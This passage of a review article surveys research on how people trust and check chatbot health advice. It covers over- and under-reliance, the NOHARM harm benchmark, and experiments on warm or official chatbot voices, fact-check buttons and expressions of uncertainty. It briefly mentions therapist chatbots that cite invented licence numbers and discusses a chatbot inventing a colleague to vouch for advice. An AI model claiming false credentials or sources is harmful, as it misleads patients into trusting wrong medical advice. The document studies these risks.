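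This pattern reflects under-reliance as well as over-trust. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for also listing wrong ones. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, roughly twice as often as participants were. Many people must have rejected the right suggestion, while others accepted a wrong one.

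Copying the whole list would not be sensible at home, because someone whose list contains both a migraine and a brain bleed still has to decide whether to call an ambulance. A few participants did seem to trust the chatbot for poor reasons. Two explained their choices by treating it much like a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A chatbot that asks about missing symptoms could recover some of the information that users leave out. Users might also reject fewer correct suggestions if the chatbot said clearly which possibility was most urgent and how sure it was. Teaching people to be more sceptical of chatbots would not have given GPT-4o the detail that the headache was sudden, and it might have led users to reject even more of the correct suggestions.

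Developers could easily miss both problems. When the researchers replaced the human participants with an LLM, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Exam scores were no better at predicting how people would do. Some models scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users handled the matching scenario correctly.

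The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each. A person with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully, but is also in pain and perhaps frightened. Patients also know things about their symptoms that no written scenario contains. The models are two years old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' gains will carry over to real users.

### How often people follow the advice

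Neither study observed what people do after asking about their own health. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in several countries in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, 30 said they had followed its advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. The paper's percentages, 48.4% and 19.4%, match a total of 62, so one person probably skipped the questions.

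With so few users, the estimates are very imprecise. The true share who followed the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 61%, and the share who cross-checked it from about 11% to 31%. But at least 18 of the 30 people who followed the advice did so without checking it, since only 12 users checked at all.

People verified and followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Yun and Bickmore see the lower rate of following advice as a sign of caution. They may be right, and this could also explain some of the missing checks, because people have little reason to verify advice they have already decided to ignore. However, the survey asked about advice in general. A third of the chatbot users had looked up diets and a third had looked up fitness, where following an unchecked tip, such as one about stretching, is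 rarely a problem.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate of following advice in a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal matter concerning their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, as did 73.0% of those who had talked about health.

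In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, though they had only talked about their hobbies. Some people may say yes because they think the researchers want them to, or because they had already planned to do what was advised. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6% alone.

Giving the chatbot participants' personal information, such as age and answers to questionnaires, raised the rate at which participants followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but commercial chatbots can draw on months of conversation. The advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

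Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that the rate at which people reported following the advice did not vary significantly with how consequential it was. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following it. The researchers suggest that users may misjudge the limits of an AI's competence.

The trial cannot establish that, because participants hardly ever received bad advice. A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, but even without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply. A person with a serious problem has more reason to follow sound advice. The trial therefore measured reliance on mostly safe advice and gives no estimate of over-reliance.

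### Distrust of advice that carries an AI label

However, people often say they prefer advice from a person, and they may judge the same words more harshly if they think a machine wrote them. Bean and colleagues list bias against algorithms as one possible reason people failed to benefit from the chatbots. They cite Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), who studied how believing an AI was involved affects people's view of medical advice.

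The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues tested whether people's trust in a medical answer depends on who they think wrote it. Before reading the answers, participants saw a label naming the author as a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with help from an AI. The labels were assigned at random, so they were often false. They had little effect on most ratings, but participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more when they believed a doctor had written them. The label naming a doctor with help from an AI did not raise trust in the same way.

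The label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers. If that pattern is real, an honest AI label would reduce trust in the good answers but not in the bad ones, which would make trust less calibrated. But only about 33 people saw each label, so the study could have missed a real effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

Yun and Bickmore's survey also suggests that people turn to humans when they want certainty. The most common way to verify information from the internet was to ask a health professional, which 40 of 132 people did. Only five of 214 used an AI tool to check what they had found through search engines and health websites.

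The quality of an AI's reasoning also affects whether people accept it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. However, most adults can assess a moral argument for themselves, while few can assess an explanation of how two drugs interact.

These findings are compatible with the high rates of acceptance. People tend to think of machines and their failings when asked about AI in general, but when they get a clear answer to a worrying question, they tend to think about the answer. People who open ChatGPT also know that an AI is replying and have decided to use it anyway. Those who distrust AI most are probably the least likely to ask it, so surveys of the public will tend to show more distrust than users feel.

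### How often newer models' advice could cause severe harm

Whether people trust a chatbot too much depends on how often it is wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, latest version July 2026) is one of the more thorough benchmarks of this. It starts from 100 cases, modelled on real ones at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Ten slightly altered versions of each case bring the total to 1,100 tasks.

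For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug. They judged how appropriate each action was and how much harm could follow from doing it wrongly or leaving it out. A mistake counted as severe only if all three agreed. Another AI then compared each model's advice with the list. Its judgments matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' judgments matched each other.

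In one published case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted dangerously to an immunotherapy infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead slowly with protective medication.

In a comparison of 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the safest system and 24.6% for the least safe. The clinical tools, which look up medical literature before answering, generally did better than the general-purpose models that most patients use.

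More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which otherwise acceptable advice left out something important, such as a necessary test. A patient could check every sentence of such an answer against a reliable website and find nothing wrong. A more useful check would be to ask what else a doctor would want to do. Over-reliance can therefore mean treating an incomplete answer as complete, as well as accepting a false statement.

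The benchmark provides only limited evidence about patients. Doctors wrote the questions and included the relevant details, which the Oxford participants often left out. But the scoring was strict, and an action that the advice implied without stating it often counted as an omission. *First, do NOHARM* warns against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real life. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated safety grading, cites an evaluation closer to lay use, in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

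Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, a higher share than following the advice of any of the models. For someone who can't see a doctor, trusting an imperfect chatbot may therefore be better than doing nothing. But these cases had already puzzled a primary care doctor, so inaction was unusually risky. Most people with a symptom can also consult a health website, which worked at least as well as the chatbots in the Oxford trial.

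The NOHARM team also ran a randomised experiment in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out the model's good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own. The second loss in the Oxford trial therefore also occurred among physicians using a much better model, again largely because of under-reliance.

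### What a falling error rate does to over-trust

Suppose a woman is 95% confident in whatever her chatbot tells her and accepts nearly all of it. If 24.6% of its answers contain a serious error, it is reliable about 75% of the time, and she over-trusts it by 20 percentage points. If she switches to a chatbot with an error rate of 2.9%, its reliability is about 97%, and the same confidence is slightly too low. Her over-trust has disappeared, but her over-reliance, *o*, is as high as before because she is no better at spotting mistakes.

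If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *o* is the share of those wrong answers that she accepts, then *e* × *o* is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. If she accepts 87% of wrong answers, as Shekar's participants did with the weaker ones, the switch reduces this share from about 21 in 100 to between two and three in 100.

The error rate *e* also affects when an answer is worth checking. If a check always finds the mistake, checking is worthwhile when *e* times the harm of acting on a wrong answer exceeds the effort of checking. The harm has to be about four times the effort at an error rate of 24.6%, and about 34 times at 2.9%. At the lower rate, it can be reasonable to accept a tip about vitamins without looking it up. A decision to stay at home with chest pain still justifies a phone call, because the possible harm is thousands of times greater than the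 effort of calling.

The NOHARM team warns that more capable systems can increase risk because people find the remaining errors harder to detect. The risk from a single answer is unlikely to rise, however. If the error rate falls from 24.6% to 2.9%, the share of errors that people accept would have to grow more than 8.5-fold to raise that risk, which is impossible if they already accept more than about 12% of errors. Total harm could still rise if people asked many more questions, asked more serious ones, or stopped seeing doctors.

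Rare errors are also harder to study. To see how people react to 30 wrong answers, a researcher would need about 120 answers from the worst system in the benchmark but more than 1,000 from the best. Experiments therefore usually include far more mistakes than a good chatbot would make. A third of the answers in Shekar's pool had low accuracy. Someone who has read hundreds of good answers in a row may well be less alert to the next bad one than Shekar's participants were.

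## Three experiments on chatbot tone and fact-checking

Shekar's participants trusted weak medical answers even though the answers were plain text. Real chatbots also greet people, remember what they said and sound pleased to help. Three experiments tested whether this conversational style makes people accept more wrong answers, and two also examined fact-checking. People tended to accept more mistakes from the chatbots that sounded most like a person, but the evidence is uneven. People who already had little trust in chatbots did much of the checking.

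### A chatty assistant that gave false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 US adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant called Aida. Each participant picked a question from a list, and Aida's answer included false claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Aida followed a script, so the researchers controlled what everyone read. According to the Russian newspaper *Vek* (2026), the false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

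Some participants used a conversational version of Aida, which greeted them, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The others used a version without these features. People who used the conversational version found the false information more credible.

The conversational style weakened the negative machine heuristic, and people who saw Aida as less cold and mechanical trusted it more. The style did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective.

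In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with someone. The two explanations are similar, since a person who feels they have company is less likely to think of a machine as cold. But because the explanation changed, the mechanism is less certain than the effect.

The researchers changed the small talk, the memory and the typing effect at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. A developer who dropped the small talk but kept the memory might gain nothing. The effect could also be larger with a real chatbot. Sundar told McVerry that generative AI answers a person's question so specifically that the reply seems tailored, and a script can do little tailoring.

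In the Penn vaccine trial, by contrast, a chatbot that gave short, chatty replies persuaded hesitant parents no better than one that used the usual style. Unlike Aida's users, who had no particular reason to argue, these parents already had a reason for refusing the vaccine. A friendly manner may be better at keeping people from raising objections than at overcoming objections they already have.

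### What a fact-checking button can do

Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the information. One group had no way to check. A second saw only a cue. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information may be incorrect, while *Vek* describes it as a "verify this information" button that did not work. A third had to click a button and check before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to click.

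The cue made almost no difference to trust. People who checked found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less. Of the 122 people who had a choice, 61 checked.

Those 61 people may have doubted Aida before they clicked, which creates a self-selection problem. Suppose 61 doubtful people would rate a false claim's credibility at 3 out of 7 and 61 trusting people would rate it at 5. If only the doubtful people click, the people who checked will give ratings two points lower than those who did not, even if the check has no effect. Comparing the two halves of the group therefore cannot isolate the effect of the check.

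The required check largely avoids self-selection because participants were randomly assigned to it. That group should have contained about as many trusting people as the group with no check, so self-selection could not explain any lower ratings. The abstract attributes the fall in credibility to "acting on" the check, which seems to cover both the people who had to click and those who chose to. It gives no separate figures for the two groups, so self-selection may have inflated the result by an unknown amount.

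Even with separate figures, the experiment would show only what happens when a check works and the answer is false. The check presumably told participants that the evidence did not support Aida's claim, so it would be unsurprising if some of them changed their minds. A real fact-checking tool may find conflicting sources or make mistakes. Since Aida's claims were false, the experiment cannot show whether checking makes people more confident in right answers, or whether a compulsory check makes them suspicious of everything.

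Self-selection also limits how much good an optional check can do when believers are less likely than sceptics to use it. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would believe a false claim, and a check changes the minds of three out of four believers who use it. If everyone has to check, 20 people still believe the claim. If 50 typical people choose to check, 50 still believe it. But if those 50 include all 20 sceptics, only 30 believers see the check, and 57 or 58 people still believe the claim.

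A checking rate of one in two may be optimistic, because Aida's button was right in front of people who were taking part in a test. Checking was much rarer among the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey. A developer could require a check after every answer, but people would probably start clicking through without reading. It might be better to require one only for answers that could do serious harm, such as a dose or advice to stop a medicine, though Liao and Sundar did not test this.

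### Who checks when checking is optional

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when checking was easy but optional. Their 199 online volunteers answered six non-medical multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology, geography and finance. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror.

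A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 displayed its answer with each question. The researchers made three of the six answers wrong. For example, some participants read that the animals were Asian elephants, when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, question the chatbot, or go to any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

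Nearly three quarters of the participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited at least one ordinary website (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, 63 visited none for any question, and 54 were in between. But when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they check.

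People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were not very good at judging which questions were. Those who thought a question was too hard for it rejected more of its answers, both wrong and right. A patient who looks up only the advice that sounds odd will probably miss plausible mistakes.

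People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to visit ordinary websites, which supports the suspicion that Aida's doubters did much of the optional checking. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, although they describe it as an attitude people brought with them. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three mistakes might well rate chatbots as less reliable, so low trust could have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

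Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out over all six questions. That balance depends on the chatbot being wrong half the time. With one that is right 95% of the time, a trusting user would do better than a sceptic who rejects answers without checking them. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" (an AI's invention of false information) helped more consistently. People who knew such terms did not check more often, but they chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong and did not do significantly worse when it was right.

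The extension gave Yazan and colleagues much better data than questionnaires could, but it also made the sample unusual. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to the request to install the extension. Those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing, and some may have fact-checked more than they normally would.

### A warm chatbot with wrong answers

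About half of the participants in the same experiment used a warm chatbot, and the rest used a neutral one. The researchers made the warm answers by having the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones, so that the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer as people using the neutral version, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.030). If half of people accepted a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, for example, doubling the odds would mean that two thirds accepted it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure in this example could plausibly be between 52% and 80%.

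Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers. It also raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. If so, warmth would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, and might hardly change how well people's trust matched the chatbot's accuracy.

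Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible even if warmth made people accept more wrong answers, because each question had four options, and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose a different wrong one. Warmth may have led some people to replace one wrong answer with another. The difference can matter a great deal in medicine, where one wrong answer may lead to a wasted purchase and another to an overdose.

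The experiment may understate the effect of warmth, because the neutral chatbot was not especially cold. Participants rated its warmth at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained their choices, and four of those disliked it. The researchers conclude that warmth works without people noticing, but participants may instead have noticed the tone and left it out of their short written answers because they considered it unimportant.

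### A second AI compared with a web search

Participants who visited more AI pages, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, got more questions right, but those who visited more ordinary websites did not. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that people could check a chatbot with other AI tools, which can combine many sources with little effort.

This advice goes further than the results support. People who consulted several AIs were more accurate overall, but they may simply be better at searching or at weighing conflicting answers. When the researchers compared each person's performance across the six questions, people were no more accurate on the questions where they visited more AI pages than they usually did. This comparison could have missed a real benefit, however, if people turned to a second AI mainly when they were struggling.

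Visiting AI pages significantly improved accuracy only when the first chatbot was right, probably because a second AI reassured people that they could accept the answer. So there is some evidence that a second AI reduces under-reliance, but no good evidence that it protects people from mistakes, which is more important for safety.

Two AIs can also make the same mistake. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and found that chatbots and AI summaries often failed on these questions for similar reasons. People might not be suspicious enough when two AIs agree. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study in which 291 people in the US trusted AI fact-checkers of social media posts as much as human ones.

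The choice of questions probably also made web search look worse than it would for much health advice. The wrong options came from misleading search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. The answer to one question, about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, depended on whether a law in Estonia counted. Someone who doubts the dose a chatbot gives for a common painkiller can usually find one clear answer on the package leaflet. Checking whether a supplement helps with fatigue is more like the experiment, because many websites disagree and some of them sell the supplement.

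### Four voices for health workers in Rajasthan

The strongest effects of a chatbot's voice come from the smallest of the three experiments. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in the Indian state of Rajasthan in August 2024. India has almost a million ASHAs, women who work in their own communities, mainly on the health of mothers and newborns. Those in the study averaged about 15 years of experience, but none had used an LLM chatbot before.

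The researchers showed them screenshots of chats on WhatsApp, the messaging app they already used for work. The chats came from four invented chatbots, which gave the same advice in different voices. Asked when a baby should get the vaccine against tuberculosis, for example, all four gave the same schedule:

- **Info-Bot** simply stated it.
- **ASHA-Bot** added that 84% of ASHAs in the area followed it.
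- **ASHA-Friend-Bot** attributed it to Radhika, an ASHA who worked nearby.
- **Health-Dept-Bot** cited the health department's guidelines.

Each ASHA compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she preferred from each pair. She then read four answers, some right and some wrong, and decided whether she would follow each one. Two were about routine matters that her training answered clearly, and two were about situations where the official advice was hard to carry out, such as when a family opposes a woman's wish to give birth in a clinic.

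The table shows the preferences and the results for the clear cases. The answer counts are calculated from the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues published. Calibrated trust is in percentage points.

| Chatbot | Preferred in | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 22 of 61 comparisons | 81.8% (9 of 11) | 55.6% (10 of 18) | 26.3 |
| ASHA-Bot | 36 of 61 | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (8 of 14) | 29.5 |
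| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 53 of 61 | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 90.0% (18 of 20) | −15.0 |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 11 of 61 | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 81.4 |

The ASHAs liked the friend's voice best and the health department's least, but they were far better at catching mistakes when the chatbot used the department's voice. The friend's negative score means they accepted its wrong answers slightly more often than its right ones. They did not accept its right answers significantly less often than the other chatbots' right answers, so the voices differed mainly in how many wrong answers the workers accepted.

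The 9.1% figure is one answer out of 11, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 40%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two voices. In the harder cases, the ASHAs accepted all 16 of the friend's wrong answers and one of the department's 14. They also accepted 15 of the friend's 16 right answers and 16 of the department's 18.

The questions could account for some of the gap. The researchers used only five for each kind of case and did not balance them perfectly across the chatbots. If the department's few wrong answers were the easiest to spot, its voice would look more protective than it is.

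### Why the official voice helped these workers

The workers' explanations were consistent with the results. One said she gave "just a quick yes" when the chatbot confirmed, in a friendly tone, something she did every day. Another already knew the right answer, and she noticed the mistake because the official style made her slow down and compare. In the harder cases, some workers took a colleague's example as evidence that the advice was correct. The chatbot falsely told one worker that a child who missed a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she agreed because the chatbot said another ASHA had given the same advice, and she thought it might be a new rule.

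The voices also changed what the chatbots claimed. When Health-Dept-Bot was wrong, it misquoted guidelines, which the workers could check against their training. When ASHA-Friend-Bot was wrong, it told them what a colleague had done. An experienced worker could not easily rule out that a colleague had stopped advising a family that refused to listen, and might have thought this reasonable. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that trusting other ASHAs normally serves these women well, because colleagues know what is possible in a village. ASHA-Friend-Bot benefited from that trust even though its claims did not come from a real colleague.

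For patients, an official voice could have the opposite effect. Someone who has never seen the guidelines cannot notice that a chatbot has misquoted them, and a reference to the health department may make the mistake more convincing. The therapist chatbots with invented licence numbers relied on the same kind of authority. An experiment with patients would have to include people who do not know the right answer, and might well show that the formal voice does little to protect them.

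### Why the preferred voice can make people less careful

In all three experiments, a more human or familiar voice made people more willing to accept false information. The effect ranged from modest in Yazan's experiment to very large among the ASHAs, probably because Yazan and colleagues changed only the manner of the answer, while Wadhwa and colleagues changed who seemed to vouch for it. A coworker's experience, unlike emojis, gives people a reason to think that an answer is true.

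The qualities that people like in a chatbot can also make them less likely to doubt its answers. The ASHAs said that the friend's voice made it easier to ask about menstruation or family planning, which they were embarrassed to raise with a doctor. One said she stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. A chatbot that never makes people feel judged would be valuable to her, but some of the discomfort she wanted to avoid also makes people stop and compare an answer with what they know. Another worker complained that the department's chatbot "was checking me instead of helping me".

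People also choose a chatbot's tone without knowing which of its answers are wrong. They can tell immediately whether it is pleasant, but they may not notice a mistake for weeks, if ever. A company that improves its product by asking users which reply they prefer will therefore learn much more about tone than about errors.

Some users say they would knowingly accept less accurate information from a chatbot because it is humanlike. In *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), 173 people in the US rated whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google for this reason, despite incorrect or misleading information. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used both daily averaged 3.5, leaning slightly towards agreement, while those who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. The survey covered searching in general, and the same people might answer differently about a drug dose.

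A chatbot with the department's official voice loses most of its benefit if workers hardly ever open the app, even if they accept its right answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and workers accept 85% of its right answers in either voice. With the friend's voice, a worker who asks 100 questions accepts about 81 right answers and between four and five wrong ones. If the official voice puts her off and she asks only 50, she accepts about 40 right answers and almost no wrong ones. Which voice is better depends on how harmful the mistakes are and whether she can get the missing 40 answers from someone else.

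Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could be friendly while a worker explores a subject, then turn formal and cite the guideline when she is about to act, for instance on a dose or a referral. They also propose combining the two voices, so that the chatbot tells a story about Radhika and adds that the guidelines recommend the same thing. No experiment has tested either idea yet. The combined voice seems riskier, because a wrong answer would come with both a colleague's example and a false claim of official support. Radhika would also have to be a real person, because a company that used an invented colleague in a finished product would be deceiving its users. The researchers did invent her, but they told the ASHAs afterwards.

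## Medical answers that state their uncertainty

The chatbots in those experiments gave people no sign of which answers might be wrong. A chatbot could instead say which answers it is unsure of, which a general disclaimer doesn't do. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with medical questions and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when some of the replies began with an admission of doubt. Later tests of showing uncertainty with percentages and highlighted words were less encouraging.

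### Replies that begin with "I'm not sure"

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues had 404 US adults from an online work platform answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most lay people would not know the answers, and a quick web search would not settle the questions. Participants could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies that Microsoft's Copilot had generated but that were presented as coming from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The replies included links to sources and were wrong for four of the questions.

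One group saw the AI's replies with no expression of doubt. For a second group, half the replies opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" instead of "Yes" or "No". A third group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth never saw the AI. The replies that expressed doubt were chosen at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

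| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

For the group without the AI, the last two columns show how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

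When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less often and were more accurate. Their confidence in its answers also fell, from 3.95 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. Calibrated trust (*a* − *o*) was about 0.22 without stated doubt and 0.38 with first-person doubt. The split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the gain in overall accuracy.

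Participants seem to have had little idea how well they were doing. All four groups rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.2 or 4.3, although their accuracy ranged from 64% to 74%.

People without the AI did slightly better than even those who saw first-person doubt, and they were faster than those who saw plain replies. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for the plain-reply group. The AI was wrong half the time, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. When it was right, its plain replies raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and when it was wrong, they lowered it by about 32. If people treated a better AI the same way, access to it would improve accuracy overall once it was right about 75% of the time. With first-person doubt, the threshold would be about 58%.

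A company might still not want its product to talk this way, because people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system than those in the other two AI groups. Most thought the system had failed to find or understand a good answer. A few suspected that the doubt was there to avoid liability, and a patient who believes that has less reason to check the answer. Chen and colleagues suggested the same motive for the Sichuan chatbot's cautions.

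### When stated doubt helps

Stated doubt makes people less willing to accept an answer. If they do nothing else, the benefit depends on which answers express the doubt. Let *k* be the fall in acceptance that doubt causes, *w* the share of wrong answers that express it, and *c* the share of correct answers that do. Over-reliance then falls by *k* × *w*, under-reliance rises by *k* × *c*, and calibrated trust changes by

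*k* × (*w* − *c*).

If doubt is equally common in right and wrong answers, the change is zero. People accept fewer wrong answers, but they reject right answers at the same rate.

People can also respond to stated doubt by checking the answer. This helps even if the doubt appears at random, because the check can separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows an invented chatbot that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reader who accepts every answer given without stated doubt. In the table, checks always find the truth, but real checks sometimes fail.

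| Answers that express doubt | Reader's response to doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *a* − *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 20 | 0.00 |
| 16 right, 4 wrong (uninformative) | Rejects half | 72 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 4 right, 16 wrong (informative) | Rejects half | 78 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 16 right, 4 wrong (uninformative) | Checks each one | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 4 right, 16 wrong (informative) | Checks each one | 80 | 4 | 0.80 |

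In Kim and colleagues' study, expressions of doubt did not indicate whether an answer was right, so checking probably explains much of the improvement they found. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person reported searching the web for 34% of the doubtful replies and 23% of the plain ones. Doubt reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by about eight percentage points and of right answers by about four. When the doubt was worded impersonally, acceptance fell by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones, which is closer to simply accepting fewer wrong answers at the expense of rejecting more right ones.

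The first-person group was also warier of replies that expressed no doubt. They accepted 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that never saw doubt expressed. Perhaps people become more careful in general when a system sometimes expresses uncertainty.

Expressions of doubt should work better if they appear when a model is more likely to be wrong, but it is not clear that chatbots can do this. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs' expressions of doubt match their accuracy poorly. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined how often the models' replies to ten invented eye emergencies included a disclaimer, such as that the AI is not a physician. For DeepSeek R1, the disclaimers had almost no correlation with the share of potentially harmful replies, so they would be of little use to a patient trying to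 identify dangerous answers.

### Percentages, scored steps and highlighted words

The closest recent test in health is by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 US participants all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed replies from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and half of the replies were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

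- a bar with a single percentage for the whole reply
- a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calibrated trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 |
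| One percentage | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 |
| Scored arguments | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 |
| Highlighted words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. All three scored lower on calibrated trust than no display, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Highlighting words significantly increased agreement with the AI, when a warning should reduce it, possibly because readers took the unhighlighted words as confirmed. The highlighting is also a poor guide to truth because it reflects how predictable each word was to the model. A word in a true sentence may get a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, while every word in a false sentence may get a high one.

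The scored arguments led people to check less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the reply without outside help. Since their accuracy did not improve, it seems more likely that people used the diagram in place of checks, although it was not an adequate substitute. They checked less even though they were the least confident in their own answers.

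The model generated the percentages itself, and the researchers deliberately kept them even when they were too high, so the experiment can't show how people would use accurate ones. Even accurate percentages have limits. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If a chatbot gives an answer 80% confidence, the patient still can't tell whether that answer is wrong, but the figure could help them decide whether to check it.

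### How strongly the words have to express doubt

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an AI's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different opening phrases in answers to trivia questions. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% that admitted "some uncertainty" before a guess, 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% that began "I'm pretty certain it's". In Kim's experiment, however, people agreed with 73% of the replies that expressed first-person doubt. Those replies then gave a full explanation with sources, which probably restored much of the trust lost through the opening words.

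People may not read milder hedges as doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Among the ten replies the researchers classed as accurate, the confidently worded ones averaged 5.4 out of 7 for sounding confident, and the tentatively worded ones averaged 5.3.

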